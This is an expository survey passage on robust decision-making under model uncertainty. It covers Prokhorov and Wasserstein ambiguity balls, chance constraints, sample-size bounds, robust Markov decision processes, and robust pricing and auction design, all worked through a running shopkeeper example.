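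A smaller order would fail for some distribution in the ball. Suppose she orders 0.985. Raising every demand between 0.965 and 0.985 by 0.02 and replacing the lowest 2% of demands with 2 gives a distribution within 0.02 of the model. Under this distribution, demand exceeds 0.985 with probability 0.035 + 0.02 = 0.055, which is more than she tolerates.

The radius r must be smaller than the allowed failure probability α. If r = 0.06, a distribution within the radius can put 6% of its mass on demand larger than any given order, so when demand has no upper limit and α is below 0.06, no order satisfies the constraint. A radius that is harmless for a bounded, smooth loss can therefore be too large for a constraint on a rare event. To guarantee a failure probability of at most 0.001, the decision-maker must know the distribution to within a Prokhorov distance of less than 0.001.

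### A ball around each draw

The enlarged constraint involves only P, but it is still a chance constraint, and chance constraints are hard to optimise over. As *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2018) notes, the decisions that satisfy a chance constraint usually form a non-convex set, even if the requirement is convex in the decision for each outcome. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its members, and most efficient optimisation methods rely on convexity.

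For example, suppose that on 5% of days a customer in town A wants one unit, on another 5% a customer in town B does, and on the remaining days nobody does. With α = 0.05, a plan that keeps one unit in A and none in B is acceptable, and so is the reverse. But their average, half a unit in each town, fails on 10% of days.

Erdoğan and Iyengar replaced the probability with a sample of N draws from P. They require the decision to satisfy the constraint at every outcome within r of every draw. If the constraint is convex in the decision, the set of decisions that pass is convex too.

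They proved that this sampled problem is, with high probability, a good approximation to the ambiguous one. The coupling deals with the ball, as above, so they only had to show that a decision that meets the constraint for N random draws rarely violates it for another. The shopkeeper, for example, orders 0.02 more than the largest draw. Her order is too small only if all N draws lie below the 0.97-quantile of P, which has probability 0.97^N, or less than 1% with 152 draws. So she can be 99% sure that her order limits the chance of running out to 5% under every distribution in the ball. The number 152 is the same for every continuous P.

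When a decision involves n quantities, the argument is longer. Suppose the requirement is convex in the decision and the cost is linear. Then at most n of the sampled constraints determine the cheapest decision, and dropping any of the others would not change it. Now imagine N + 1 draws, one of which is set aside while the decision-maker solves the problem with the rest. Her decision can fail on the missing draw only if that draw is one of the n or fewer that matter among all N + 1. Since every draw is equally likely to be the missing one, the chance of this is at most n/(N + 1). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the decision fails the enlarged constraint more than 3% of the time is then at most

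n / (0.03 × (N + 1)).

For ten quantities and 99% confidence, this requires 33,333 draws. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed this approach for ordinary chance constraints. A sharper bound that Campi and Simone Garatti published in 2008 reduces the number of draws in the same case to about 620.

These bounds cover only the cheapest decision. Learning theory, on which Erdoğan and Iyengar also drew, gives bounds for every decision that satisfies the sampled constraints. These bounds require the decisions' violation sets to have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of outcomes from which they can pick out every subset. The shopkeeper's violation sets are the demands above some threshold. They can include or exclude any single demand, but they cannot include the smaller of two demands and exclude the larger, so their VC dimension is 1. A standard bound that Anselm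 Blumer and colleagues published in 1989 then requires 2,336 draws, although 152 are enough.

Using more draws increases confidence but makes the order more cautious. With 152 draws the average order is about 1.013, which exceeds the 0.99 she needs and even the largest demand possible under the model. With 10,000 draws it is almost 1.02. If her model were a normal distribution, the order would keep growing with the number of draws, because it has to cover the largest draw.

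### Whether the sampled problem can be solved

Each ball contains infinitely many outcomes, so *On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) calls the sampled problem intractable. Erdoğan and Iyengar say it can be solved efficiently in theory and in practice. Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on the constraint and the distance used.

Suppose the shopkeeper buys two goods at uncertain prices and must stay within a budget. In one draw the prices are 2 and 3, and she plans to buy 20 units of the first good and 15 of the second, at a cost of 85. If distance is the sum of the absolute price changes, the worst change within 0.1 raises the price of the first good by 0.1, because she buys more of it, and the cost becomes 87. If distance is straight-line distance, the worst increase in cost is 0.1 times the length of the vector (20, 15), which is 25, so the cost becomes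 87.5. In both cases, a single inequality requiring the worst-case cost to stay within budget replaces the infinitely many budget constraints for prices within 0.1 of the draw.

More generally, a function that is convex in the outcome takes its largest value over a ball at a corner, if the ball has corners. If distance is the sum of absolute changes, a ball in m dimensions has 2m corners, so each draw imposes only 2m constraints. If distance is the largest absolute change, the ball has 2ᵐ corners, which is more than a billion for 30 prices. For constraints that are not convex in the outcome, finding the worst point of a ball can be hard even for one draw.

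*On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* studies problems with finitely many candidate distributions and outcomes. In this setting, the decision-maker does not need a reference distribution as the centre of a ball and can choose which distribution to sample from.

### Setting the radius from data

If the shopkeeper has only past records, P is the empirical distribution of those records. The radius must then be at least the distance from P to the true distribution, but smaller than α.

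Suppose first that true demand is uniform between 0 and 1. Pairing the records with the true distribution by rank moves no mass farther than the largest gap between the two distribution functions, so the Prokhorov distance is at most this gap. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant Pascal Massart found in 1990, bounds the probability that the gap exceeds ε by 2 exp(−2nε²) for n records. With 4,612 records, the distance is therefore at most 0.02 with probability at least 95%. At most 3% of the records, or 138, may then lie above x − 0.02, so she orders 0.02 more than the 139th-largest record.

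If she knows only that demand lies between 0 and 1, she can divide the interval into 50 cells of width 0.02. Mass that stays in its cell moves at most 0.02. The share that has to leave its cell is the total variation distance between the true and the recorded cell probabilities. With k cells and n records, this distance is on average at most ½√(k/n), so she needs 31,250 records to bring the bound down to 0.02.

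The same calculation for records with m quantities, all between 0 and 1, uses the largest difference in any quantity as the distance between records. The number of cells of width ε is then (1/ε)ᵐ, and the bound reaches ε at

n = 1 / (4ε^(m+2)).

For ε = 0.02, this is about 1.6 million records with two quantities and 78 million with three. No argument could reduce these numbers much for all distributions at once. If the true distribution puts equal probability on k = 50 points slightly more than 0.02 apart, the Prokhorov distance equals total variation whenever the Prokhorov distance is at most 0.02. With n records, total variation averages about 0.4√(k/n), which is close to the bound.

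Smoother distributions need fewer records. *Minimax grid matching and empirical measures*, by Peter Shor and Joseph Yukich, settles a question that Richard Dudley raised in 1969 about the uniform distribution. It matches n random points in a d-dimensional cube with the points of a regular grid so that the longest match is as short as possible. For d of at least 3, the length of this match shrinks at the rate

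(log n / n)^(1/d),

and the paper uses this to find the exact order of the Prokhorov distance. Leaving aside the unknown constant, a distance of 0.02 takes about 1.8 million records for three quantities and about 7 billion for five.

If the records are clean, independent draws, covering the whole distribution is far more than the shopkeeper needs. The largest of 59 such records exceeds the 0.95-quantile with probability 95%, so she could order that amount. The ball also protects her if future demand differs from past demand or if the records are flawed. If rounding and other faults can shift the distribution by a distance of up to 0.005, she adds 0.005 to the radius that covers the sampling error.

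No such calculation works for total variation when the quantities are continuous, because Devroye and Györfi proved that no estimator comes within 1/4 of the true distribution in every case. With α = 0.05, a radius of 1/4 would be far too large. If demand can take only 50 values, the bound ½√(50/n) applies, and total variation is as usable as the Prokhorov distance.

### The move to Wasserstein balls

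*Optimization under Uncertainty in the Era of Big Data and Deep Learning* (2019) places the Prokhorov ball early in a sequence of methods for chance constraints. Earlier methods used sets that fix only the mean and variance, which do not shrink to the true distribution as data accumulate. Later methods used balls in Kullback–Leibler divergence. With these, the constraint reduces to an ordinary chance constraint under the model with a smaller tolerated violation probability α. For example, a radius of 0.02 reduces α from 0.05 to about 0.018. The violation set stays the same, so the ball does not protect against small shifts in outcomes. More recent work has mostly used Wasserstein balls.

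The best-known argument for this move concerns divergences. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) gives the example of a poor camera that records an image with too little contrast, so that dark pixels become lighter and light ones darker. The paper compares the recorded histogram of grey levels with the histograms of the true image and of a third image that is too dark to show much detail. In Kullback–Leibler divergence the true image is farther from the recorded one (5.05) than the dark image is (2.33), so any ball large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. Wasserstein distance reverses the order, with 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one. A divergence compares the frequency of each grey level separately and ignores how similar two levels look.

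This argument does not apply to the Prokhorov distance, which takes the distance between outcomes into account. But grey levels run from 0 to 255 in whole steps, so the Prokhorov distance equals total variation here unless one first rescales the levels, for example to between 0 and 1. A Wasserstein distance does not need this rescaling, because a change of unit only multiplies it by a constant.

The stronger reason is that a Wasserstein ball gives useful bounds for losses without an upper limit, for which the worst case over any Prokhorov ball is infinite. In a Wasserstein ball, a mass that moves farther uses up more of the radius. Gao and Kleywegt turn this trade-off into a formula. For a ball of radius θ around P, the worst expected loss is the smallest value over all λ ≥ 0 of

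λθ + E_P[ largest value over z of (ℓ(z) − λ d(z, Z)) ].

Here λ is a penalty per unit of distance. The worst case moves each draw Z to the outcome z that maximizes the loss minus λ times the distance from Z. In the newsvendor problem with b = 3, h = 1 and an order of 0.75, if λ is below 3, this penalized loss grows without limit as demand increases. At λ = 3 no move increases it, and the formula gives 3θ + 0.375. For θ = 0.04 this equals 0.495, the value found earlier from the Lipschitz bound.

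Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, showed that the problem can often be solved exactly. If P is an empirical distribution and the loss is the largest of finitely many concave functions of the outcome, the worst expected loss is the value of a finite convex programme, and in many cases of a linear one. Before that, researchers had relied on global optimisation methods, which were slow and could miss the optimum. Gao and Kleywegt describe the worst distribution, whenever one exists. It is formed by moving each data point to a single new place, except that one point may be split between two.

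The radius can again come from data. Let β be the accepted probability that the ball misses the true distribution. For m quantities and enough records, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn use the radius

( log(c₁/β) / (c₂N) )^(1/max(m, 2)),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the tails of the distribution and on m. With ten quantities, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as many records. They also point out that this radius is too cautious in practice, partly because the constants are loose and partly because the worst expected loss can exceed the true one even if the ball misses the truth. They recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation, which tries several radii on part of the data and compares the resulting decisions on the rest, or by repeatedly resampling the records.

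The formula requires light tails, meaning that the expected value of exp(‖Z‖ᵃ) is finite for some a > 1. This excludes any distribution with a power-law tail. The cell argument for the Prokhorov distance has a much milder requirement, because one can group all outcomes beyond some large value into a single cell.

Wasserstein balls also fail for some losses. If the loss is the square of demand and the model is a point mass at 0, nature can move a mass of θ/t to the value t. This uses the whole radius θ, but the expected loss is θt, which grows without limit as t increases. Gao and Kleywegt prove that the worst case is always infinite when the loss grows faster than the distance moved. A Wasserstein distance that averages a higher power of the distance, here the square, fixes this. Jumps in the loss remain a problem, as in a Prokhorov ball.

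### Chance constraints over a Wasserstein ball

For rare violations, Wasserstein balls are often the more cautious choice. To break a chance constraint, nature needs to push only a share α of the mass over the edge, and it spends the whole radius on the draws nearest to the edge. The constraint therefore holds under every distribution in the ball if moving the nearest share α to a violation would cost at least θ. (Draws that already violate cost nothing.)

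Under the uniform model with α = 0.05, the 5% of draws nearest to an order x of at least 1 are those from 0.95 to 1, which average 0.975. Moving them just above x takes an average move of x − 0.975, for a Wasserstein distance of 0.05(x − 0.975). Setting this equal to θ = 0.005, the distance between the uniform distribution and its rounded version, gives x = 1.075. A Prokhorov ball of radius 0.005 covers the same rounding but requires an order of only 0.96. The gap is much larger if each ball has to cover one draw in 100 becoming 1,000.

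| Change the ball has to cover | Order, Prokhorov ball | Order, Wasserstein ball |
|---|---|---|
| Every draw rounded up to two decimals | 0.96 | 1.075 |
| One draw in 100 replaced by 1,000 | 0.97 | about 201 |

The comparison reverses for the shopkeeper's expected loss when demand has no upper limit. The better ball depends on whether she cares about how often demand exceeds her stock or how large the shortage is. Later work computes worst-case expected losses over balls with separate allowances for distance and probability.

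According to *Optimization under Uncertainty in the Era of Big Data and Deep Learning*, chance constraints over Wasserstein balls can be reformulated exactly as mixed-integer conic constraints. These involve yes-or-no variables, for example to mark the records for which the decision may violate the constraint, so large problems can take very long to solve. *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Optimization under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* instead uses a convex approximation based on expected shortfall, which the paper calls conditional value-at-risk. For the shopkeeper, x must then be at least the expected shortfall of demand at the 95% level, 0.975, plus θ/α. With θ = 0.005 this is again 1.075, so here the approximation is no stricter than the exact constraint. At θ = 0 it requires 0.975, although 0.95 is enough.

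### Repeated decisions

A shopkeeper who carries unsold stock over to the next day faces a Markov decision process. Each day she observes a state (her stock) and chooses an action (her order), and a random disturbance (demand) determines the day's cost and the next state. Costs t days ahead are weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. In a robust Markov decision process, nature picks the distribution of each day's demand from an ambiguity set after seeing the history and the order.

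Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, takes a ball around the empirical distribution of N recorded disturbances as the ambiguity set. The results hold for any distance if convergence in that distance implies weak convergence and there is a bound on the probability that the empirical distribution lies outside a given radius of the truth. The worst-case cost then converges to the true optimal cost as data accumulate. At any finite N, it also exceeds, with high probability, the cost that the robust policy will actually incur. Planning with the empirical distribution alone does not guarantee this, and Ramani constructs an example in which, at every sample size, the planned cost is not an upper bound on the actual cost at high confidence levels.

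The ball applies to each day's demand given the past, not to the distribution of whole paths. This normally excludes a process in which the later decimals of Monday's demand reveal Tuesday's, because Tuesday's demand given Monday's would be a point mass. If the worst distribution in the ball can raise one day's expected cost, including its effect on later costs, by at most e, it can raise the total over all days by at most e/(1 − γ). For a cost with Lipschitz constant L and range M, e is at most (L + M)r. With L = M = 3, r = 0.02 and γ = 0.9, the total rises by at most 1.2.

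To find a radius for the Prokhorov ball, Ramani starts from the one for the Wasserstein ball. An inequality of Dudley's implies that

Prokhorov ≤ √(1.5 × Wasserstein),

so if a Wasserstein radius θ covers the true distribution with a given probability, the Prokhorov radius √(1.5θ) does too. This makes the guarantee easy to prove, but the radius is large. A Wasserstein radius of 0.02 becomes a Prokhorov radius of 0.173. The inequality Prokhorov² ≤ Wasserstein, which Gibbs and Su prove, would give 0.141.

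The square root also slows the convergence. The table shows roughly how many times more records are needed to halve the radius, ignoring logarithms.

| Quantities per record | Uniform distribution | Any distribution on a cube, by cells | Any light-tailed distribution, via Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 32 | 64 |
| 5 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |

For total variation, Ramani gives a radius only when the disturbance can take finitely many values. The results also assume bounded costs, and Ramani leaves unbounded costs to future work. Ramani notes that solving robust Markov decision processes on general spaces is computationally hard, and suggests using the structure of the chosen distance and replacing continuous spaces with finite grids.

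## From 2011: prices and auctions that survive a wrong model

So far the shopkeeper has chosen only how much to stock. If she also sets the price, her earnings jump at a threshold, much as a penalty does. Suppose she offers one item to one buyer for 1.00. If the buyer values it at 1.01, she earns 1.00, but if he values it at 0.99, he doesn't buy it and she earns nothing. Hart and Nisan (2024) begin *The Root of Revenue Continuity* with this example and remedy the problem by lowering the price to 0.98, so that she sells in both cases and gives up only 0.02.

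As with the larger order that satisfies an ambiguous chance constraint, she moves her decision away from the jump. Let P be the model distribution of the buyer's value Z, let p be a price, and let s = P(Z ≥ p) be the model's probability of a sale. If the true distribution Q is within Prokhorov distance ε of P, Prokhorov's inequality for the set of values from p upwards gives

Q(Z ≥ p − ε) ≥ s − ε.

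At the price p − ε she therefore earns, on average, at least

(p − ε)(s − ε) ≥ ps − (p + s)ε.

With p = 1, s = 1 and ε = 0.02, this guarantees 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. The figure is below 0.98 because the ball also allows 2% of buyers to have no interest in the item.

### One price for a whole neighbourhood

In *Robust monopoly pricing*, Bergemann and Schlag (2011) asked which price a monopolist should set if she knows only that the distribution of values lies in a neighbourhood of a model. They considered a maximin seller, who maximises her worst-case revenue, and a minimax-regret seller, who minimises the worst-case gap between what she earns and what she could have earned had she known more. Both set a lower price than they would without uncertainty.

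A Prokhorov ball of radius r around the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 illustrates the maximin case. For any price p, the worst distribution lowers every value by r and also moves a share r of the buyers from the top to 0. A share 1 − p − 2r still buys, so the revenue is

p(1 − p − 2r),

which is largest at p = 1/2 − r. With r = 0.02 the seller charges 0.48 instead of 0.50. This hardly matters here, because 0.48 guarantees 0.2304 and 0.50 guarantees 0.23. It matters a great deal when many buyers have nearly the same value, as in the example with 1.01 and 0.99.

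Maximin leads to a fixed price, but Bergemann and Schlag find that minimax regret always calls for a random one. The reason is easiest to see when the seller knows only that the value v lies between 0 and 1. If she posts a fixed price p, her regret is almost p when v is just below p, and 1 − p when v is 1. Her best fixed price is therefore 0.5, which leaves a regret of up to 0.5.

Now suppose the seller draws the price p at random between 1/e (about 0.37) and 1, with density 1/p. A buyer whose value v is above 1/e pays on average the integral of p × (1/p) from 1/e to v, which is v − 1/e, so the seller's regret is 1/e for every such value. If v is below 1/e, she sells nothing and her regret is v, which is less than 1/e. A random price helps because no single value lies just below all the prices she might charge.

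### Truthful auctions

With several bidders, the seller needs a mechanism, a rule that uses the bidders' reported values to decide who gets which items and what each bidder pays. A mechanism is truthful if no bidder can gain by misreporting. The strong version requires this whatever the other bidders report, while the weaker version requires it only on average over the other bidders' values, provided that they report honestly. A mechanism is nearly truthful, with tolerance η, if misreporting gains a bidder at most η on average. The mechanisms in this literature also ensure that an honest bidder never loses by taking part.

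In 1981, Roger Myerson found the auction with the highest expected revenue for a single item and independent bidders. Bidding truthfully in it is optimal whatever the others bid, so an error in the model can reduce the seller's revenue but cannot give anyone a reason to lie. Brustle and colleagues make this auction robust by planning for the worst distribution in a ball, as with the single price. They lower every value in the model by ε, move the top ε of the probability to the bottom, and run Myerson's auction for the resulting distribution. With one item, higher values never reduce this auction's revenue, so it earns at least as much under any true distribution in the ball as under the worst one.

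The Lévy distance is enough for this, since a single item involves only events of the form "the value is at least p". With n bidders whose values are at most H, the revenue falls short of the best possible under the truth by at most

(6nH + 3nε + 2)ε.

For two bidders with H = 1 and ε = 0.001, that is 0.014. The best auction for two bidders with uniform values earns about 0.417.

### Several items at once

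This method fails when the seller has several items, because the best revenue can fall when buyers' values rise, as Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny had shown. The best mechanism may involve bundles and lotteries, and it has no known simple description. Andrew Yao showed that mechanisms that are truthful in the strong sense sometimes earn only a fraction of the optimal revenue. Brustle and colleagues therefore use mechanisms that are truthful on average, but whether a mechanism is truthful on average depends on the distribution.

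*On the Robustness of Mechanism Design under Total Variation Distance*, by Makur, Mertzanidis and colleagues, gives a small example of how a slight error in the assumed distribution can make lying profitable. Ann and Bob each value an item at 1 or 2 with equal probability. If Ann reports 2, she gets it for 1.50. If she reports 1, she gets it for 1 when Bob also reports 1, and otherwise Bob gets it for 2. When Ann's value is 2, she gains 0.50 by reporting truthfully. If she reports 1 instead, she gains 1 with probability 0.5, which is also 0.50 on average, so she has no reason to lie. But if Bob's value is 1 with probability 0.5 + ε, lying gains her 0.50 + ε on average, so the mechanism is truthful only to within ε.

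The guarantee of Brustle and colleagues for several items rests on these assumptions:

- Every bidder's value for every item lies between 0 and H.
- The bidders' values are independent of one another, although one bidder's values for different items may depend on each other in any way.
- A small change in a bidder's values for single items changes her value for any set of items by at most a fixed multiple of that change. This holds, for example, if she adds up the values of the items she gets.

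Suppose that there are n bidders who add up their values for m items, and that each bidder's true distribution is within Prokhorov distance ε of the model. Any mechanism that is truthful under the model can then be turned into one that is nearly truthful under the truth, with a tolerance η of the order of

nmHε + m√(nHε).

If the bidders report honestly, the new mechanism's revenue is at most a multiple of nη below what the original mechanism earns under the model. The same mechanism works for every true distribution in the ball.

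Bidders can still gain up to η by lying, and the revenue guarantee assumes that they report honestly despite this small gain.

The proof first handles total variation distance. If the total variation distances between the bidders' true and model distributions add up to ρ, one can couple the true and model values so that they differ with probability at most ρ. A mechanism designed for the model then works almost as well under the true distributions. For additive bidders, the possible gain from lying rises by at most 2mHρ, and the revenue falls by at most nmHρ.

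A real bidder may have values that the model rules out, and the original mechanism does not specify how to handle them. The new mechanism replaces such a report with whichever of the model's values would be best for her on average, or lets her stay out if that is better for her. It also rescales her payment to a fixed fraction of the value she receives, so she never pays more than that value.

For Prokhorov distance, Strassen's theorem gives a coupling in which true and model values are usually close but seldom equal. If the seller knew this coupling, she could replace each reported value with a nearby model value and run the original mechanism on those values. But the coupling depends on the true distribution, which she knows only to be somewhere in the ball.

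For example, suppose the model gives values of 0.30 and 0.32 equal probability. She should translate a report of 0.31 as 0.30 if the true values are 0.31 and 0.33 with equal probability, but as 0.32 if they are 0.29 and 0.31 with equal probability. Both of these distributions are at distance 0.01 from the model, so no single translation works for every distribution in the ball.

The existence of such a coupling still proves that the best revenue under the true distribution is close to the best revenue under the model. The seller then knows that a good mechanism exists, but not which one it is.

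### The random grid

Brustle and colleagues solve the problem by rounding all values to a randomly placed grid. With one item, the seller picks a width δ, draws a starting point uniformly between 0 and δ, and places grid lines there and at every interval of δ above it. She then rounds each value down to the nearest line, or to 0 if there is no line below it. With several items, she draws a separate starting point for each.

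Rounding to a fixed grid would not be enough. With lines at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on, point masses at 0.499 and 0.501 round down to 0.4 and 0.5, and their total variation distance remains 1. If the grid has the same spacing but a random starting point, a line falls between the two points with probability only 0.002/0.1 = 0.02. In the other 98% of cases, both round to the same point and their total variation distance becomes 0.

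If two values differ by a, a line falls between them with probability at most a/δ. For two lists of values for several items, the probability that a line separates the two values of at least one item is at most the sum of the differences, divided by δ. This sum is the distance between the lists, so the bound does not depend on the number of items.

Now take a coupling in which the true and model values are within ε of each other, except with probability at most ε. After rounding they differ with probability at most ε + ε/δ. Averaged over the position of the grid, the total variation distance between the two rounded distributions is therefore at most

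(1 + 1/δ)ε.

Setting δ = √ε gives ε + √ε, which is 0.11 for ε = 0.01 and a grid of width 0.1. The coupling appears only in the proof, and the seller can do the rounding without knowing it.

The actual total variation can be much smaller than the bound. For uniform values and a model that rounds them up to two decimals, the Prokhorov distance is 0.005, and the bound for a width of 0.1 is 0.055. Every full cell contains ten of the model's hundred points, so it has probability 0.1 under both distributions. The distributions differ only in the two incomplete cells at the ends, by 0.005 on average, so total variation falls from 1 to about 0.005.

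The seller runs the mechanism as follows:

- She collects the bids and then draws the position of the grid.
- She rounds the model to this grid and builds a mechanism for the rounded model. Given a rounded value, it draws a fresh value from the part of the model in the same cell and applies the original mechanism to that.
- She extends this mechanism to rounded values that the model rules out, in the way described above for total variation.
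- She rounds the actual bids and runs the extended mechanism on them, with slightly adjusted payments.

None of these steps uses the true distribution, which is why one mechanism covers the whole ball.

A wide grid distorts the values, while a narrow one leaves the rounded distributions far apart. With one bidder, one item, H = 1 and grid width δ, the two errors add up to roughly δ + (1 + 1/δ)ε, ignoring constant factors. For ε = 0.01, this is 1.02 at a width of 0.01, 0.21 at 0.1 and 0.53 at 0.5. The best width is about √ε, which explains the square root in the guarantee.

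Comparing with the best possible revenue under the true distribution adds a second square root, because a nearly truthful mechanism can earn more than any truthful one, by up to 2n√(mHη) for additive bidders. According to the summary by Brustle and colleagues, the best truthful revenues under the model and the true distribution therefore differ by at most a multiple of nη + n√(mHη). Since η shrinks like √ε, the last term shrinks only like the fourth root of ε, so the seller must know the distribution ten thousand times more precisely to make that term ten times smaller.

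With a single buyer the mechanism can be made exactly truthful, by a method that the literature credits to Noam Nisan. The seller multiplies every payment by 1 − √η and lets the buyer choose whichever option he likes best. Suppose he leaves the option intended for him, which cost s, for one that cost s′. Before the discount this would have gained him at most η. The discount is worth √η × s on the intended option and √η × s′ on the other, so he switches only if √η × (s − s′) ≤ η, or

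s′ ≥ s − √η.

With η = 0.0001, a 1% discount ensures that he never moves to an option that was more than 0.01 cheaper.

### Learning an auction from samples

Sellers usually estimate the distribution of values from earlier sales or market research. The robustness theorem lets them first estimate the distribution to within a small Prokhorov distance, then compute a good mechanism for the estimate, and finally make that mechanism robust. If the records contain small errors, a larger radius can cover those too.

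If a bidder's values for m items are independent, reaching a distance of ε takes on the order of m³H/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithms. For ten items with H = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about a million samples. Dividing the space of values into cells, without assuming independence, would take about 250 billion, even if the distance between two lists of values were only the largest difference in any item.

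Shaddin Dughmi, Li Han and Nisan showed that if a buyer's values for different items can depend on each other in any way, the number of samples that any method needs can grow exponentially with the number of items. This holds even if the seller wants only a constant fraction of the best revenue from a single buyer who needs just one item.

Brustle and colleagues assume a structure between these extremes, a Bayesian network in which each quantity depends directly on at most d others. Their example is a buyer's values for an umbrella, sunglasses, skis and a surfboard. All four depend on the state where the buyer lives and are independent given that state. Any two values are correlated, even given the other two, but d is only 1. The seller does not have to observe the state or know which quantities depend on which.

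Suppose there are 20 goods, every value takes one of 10 levels, and the buyer lives in one of 10 states. An unrestricted distribution assigns probabilities to 10²⁰ combinations of values. The network has 21 quantities, each with at most 10 × 10 conditional probabilities, so the seller has to estimate at most 2,100 numbers. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to this figure divided by ε², apart from logarithms and an extra factor for the hidden state. In general, the number of samples is polynomial in the number of items and exponential only in d. Brustle and colleagues prove similar bounds for Markov random fields, in which quantities interact in undirected groups of at most d.

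When values take finitely many levels, the seller can learn their distribution in total variation. For continuous values, she has to use Prokhorov distance instead and assume that each conditional distribution changes gradually with the quantities it depends on. For d = 1, the number of samples then grows like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε².

Earlier methods did not separate estimation from design. Yannai Gonczarowski and Matthew Weinberg, for instance, drew up a finite list of mechanisms guaranteed to contain a nearly optimal one. They then needed enough samples to rank every mechanism on the list, a number that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. For independent items the length is exponential, so a polynomial number of samples is enough, but for correlated items it is doubly exponential, so the number of samples becomes exponential.

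### Total variation for other aims and for dependent bidders

In 2023, Makur and colleagues presented results that still use total variation but drop other assumptions. The seller may pursue any objective whose value lies in a range of length V, such as the total benefit to the bidders. If the bidders report honestly, the earlier bound for bounded losses applies to any mechanism, even if the bidders are not independent. The expected value of the objective then changes by at most Vδ, where δ is the total variation distance.

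For mechanisms that are truthful in the strong sense, nothing more is needed, and the best one for the model is within 2Vδ of the best one for the truth. For mechanisms that are truthful only on average, Makur and colleagues prove a weaker form of truthfulness. For any q between 0 and 1, a bidder can gain at most 8Hδ/q by lying, except when her own value falls in a set of probability at most q. With H = 1, δ = 0.0001 and q = 0.01, the gain is at most 0.08 with probability at least 99%.

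The exception exists because the bidders' values may depend on each other. Suppose Ann has a rare value with probability 0.0001. The model can be completely wrong about Bob's value in that case and still be within total variation 0.0001 of the truth, so Ann may gain a lot by lying when she has the rare value. This cannot happen if the bidders' values are independent, because Ann then learns nothing about Bob's value from her own. The result for truthfulness on average also requires that the model and the truth allow the same values, an assumption Brustle and colleagues do not need.

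One application concerns sellers who want a simple rule. If a single buyer's values for the items are independent, the better of two simple methods, selling each item separately or all of them as one bundle, earns at least a sixth of the best revenue. If the values are only within total variation δ of being independent, it earns at least

(best revenue)/6 − 7Hδ/6,

where H is the most that the buyer could pay for everything. For H = 1, a best revenue of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee falls from 0.083 to 0.072. Rounding would make this guarantee worthless, since it can raise δ to 1.

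### Values without an upper limit

All of these guarantees contain H or V, the largest amount at stake. For a single buyer with additive values, Hart and Reny proved in *The Better Half of Selling Separately* (2017), which is mainly about how much a seller loses by pricing two goods separately, that the best revenue is continuous in Prokhorov distance if the values have a common bound. If a buyer's values for all goods together never exceed M, with M at least 1, and two distributions are within π of each other, their best revenues differ by at most

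(2M + 1)√π.

For M = 1 and π = 0.01, this bound is 0.3. For a single good, lowering the price as described at the start gives a much smaller bound, (M + 1)π = 0.02.

The bound on values is essential. Hart and Reny show this with the earlier distribution that puts probability 1/M on the value M and the rest on 0. Its Prokhorov distance from the distribution that always gives the value 0 is only 1/M, yet a price of M earns 1 on average under the first distribution and nothing under the second.

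This can happen with ordinary bad data, such as the earlier records of uniform values in which one entry in a hundred is 1,000. According to those records, a price of 0.50 earns about 0.25 per buyer and a price of 1,000 earns 10, so a seller who trusts them charges 1,000 and sells nothing. If she knows that no value exceeds 1, she can treat the stray entries as 1, and her best price is then 0.505, close to the correct price of 0.50.

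A seller who charges p − ε earns at most (p + s)ε less than her model predicts, however large the true values can be. Buyers with unexpectedly high values cannot reduce her revenue, but she may miss the chance to charge them more. Her loss can be large only if the model leads her to set a very high price, as the bad records did. Similarly, if a sequence of distributions converges weakly, the best revenue along the sequence cannot, in the limit, be lower than the best revenue for the limiting distribution, but it can be higher.

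### A square-root inequality and a uniform discount

Hart and Nisan avoid the need for a bound by using the Wasserstein distance W, with the differences between values added up over the goods. For any two distributions X and Y of one buyer's additive values,

|√Rev(X) − √Rev(Y)| ≤ √W(X, Y),

where Rev is the revenue of the best mechanism. In the example with value M, both the Wasserstein distance and the revenue of the better distribution are 1, and the two sides are equal.

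The proof compares two buyers facing the same mechanism. Let q(x) be the list of probabilities with which a buyer with values x gets each good, and let s(x) be his payment. Take a buyer with values x and another with values λy, where λ is slightly more than 1. Since the mechanism is truthful, neither gains by pretending to be the other:

q(x)·x − s(x) ≥ q(λy)·x − s(λy),

q(λy)·λy − s(λy) ≥ q(x)·λy − s(x).

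Dividing the lower inequality by λ and adding it to the upper one gives

(q(x) − q(λy))·(x − y) ≥ (1 − 1/λ)(s(x) − s(λy)).

Probabilities differ by at most 1, so the left side is at most the distance between x and y. Therefore

s(x) ≤ s(λy) + λ/(λ − 1) × (distance between x and y).

The buyer with values x may pay much more than a buyer with values y, as the example with 1.01 and 0.99 shows. But he cannot pay much more than a buyer whose values are y scaled up a little.

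Now average this over the coupling of X and Y with the smallest average distance. Scaling all values by λ also scales the best revenue by λ, just as a change of currency would, so

Rev(X) ≤ λ Rev(Y) + λ/(λ − 1) × W(X, Y).

The right side is smallest at λ = 1 + √(W/Rev(Y)), where it equals (√Rev(Y) + √W)². Taking square roots and then exchanging X and Y gives the result.

The scaling also shows the seller what to do. If she multiplies all prices by 1 − η, a buyer with values y makes the same choices as a buyer with values y/(1 − η) would make at the old prices. A uniform discount therefore does the work of λ. If a mechanism earns R under the model X, and the truth Y is within Wasserstein distance W of X, a discount of

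η = √(W/R)

guarantees at least (√R − √W)² under Y, provided that W is less than R. The goods on offer and the probabilities in any lotteries stay the same, and only the prices change. Hart and Nisan trace the idea of lowering prices to absorb errors to several earlier papers, most of which also had to change the allocations.

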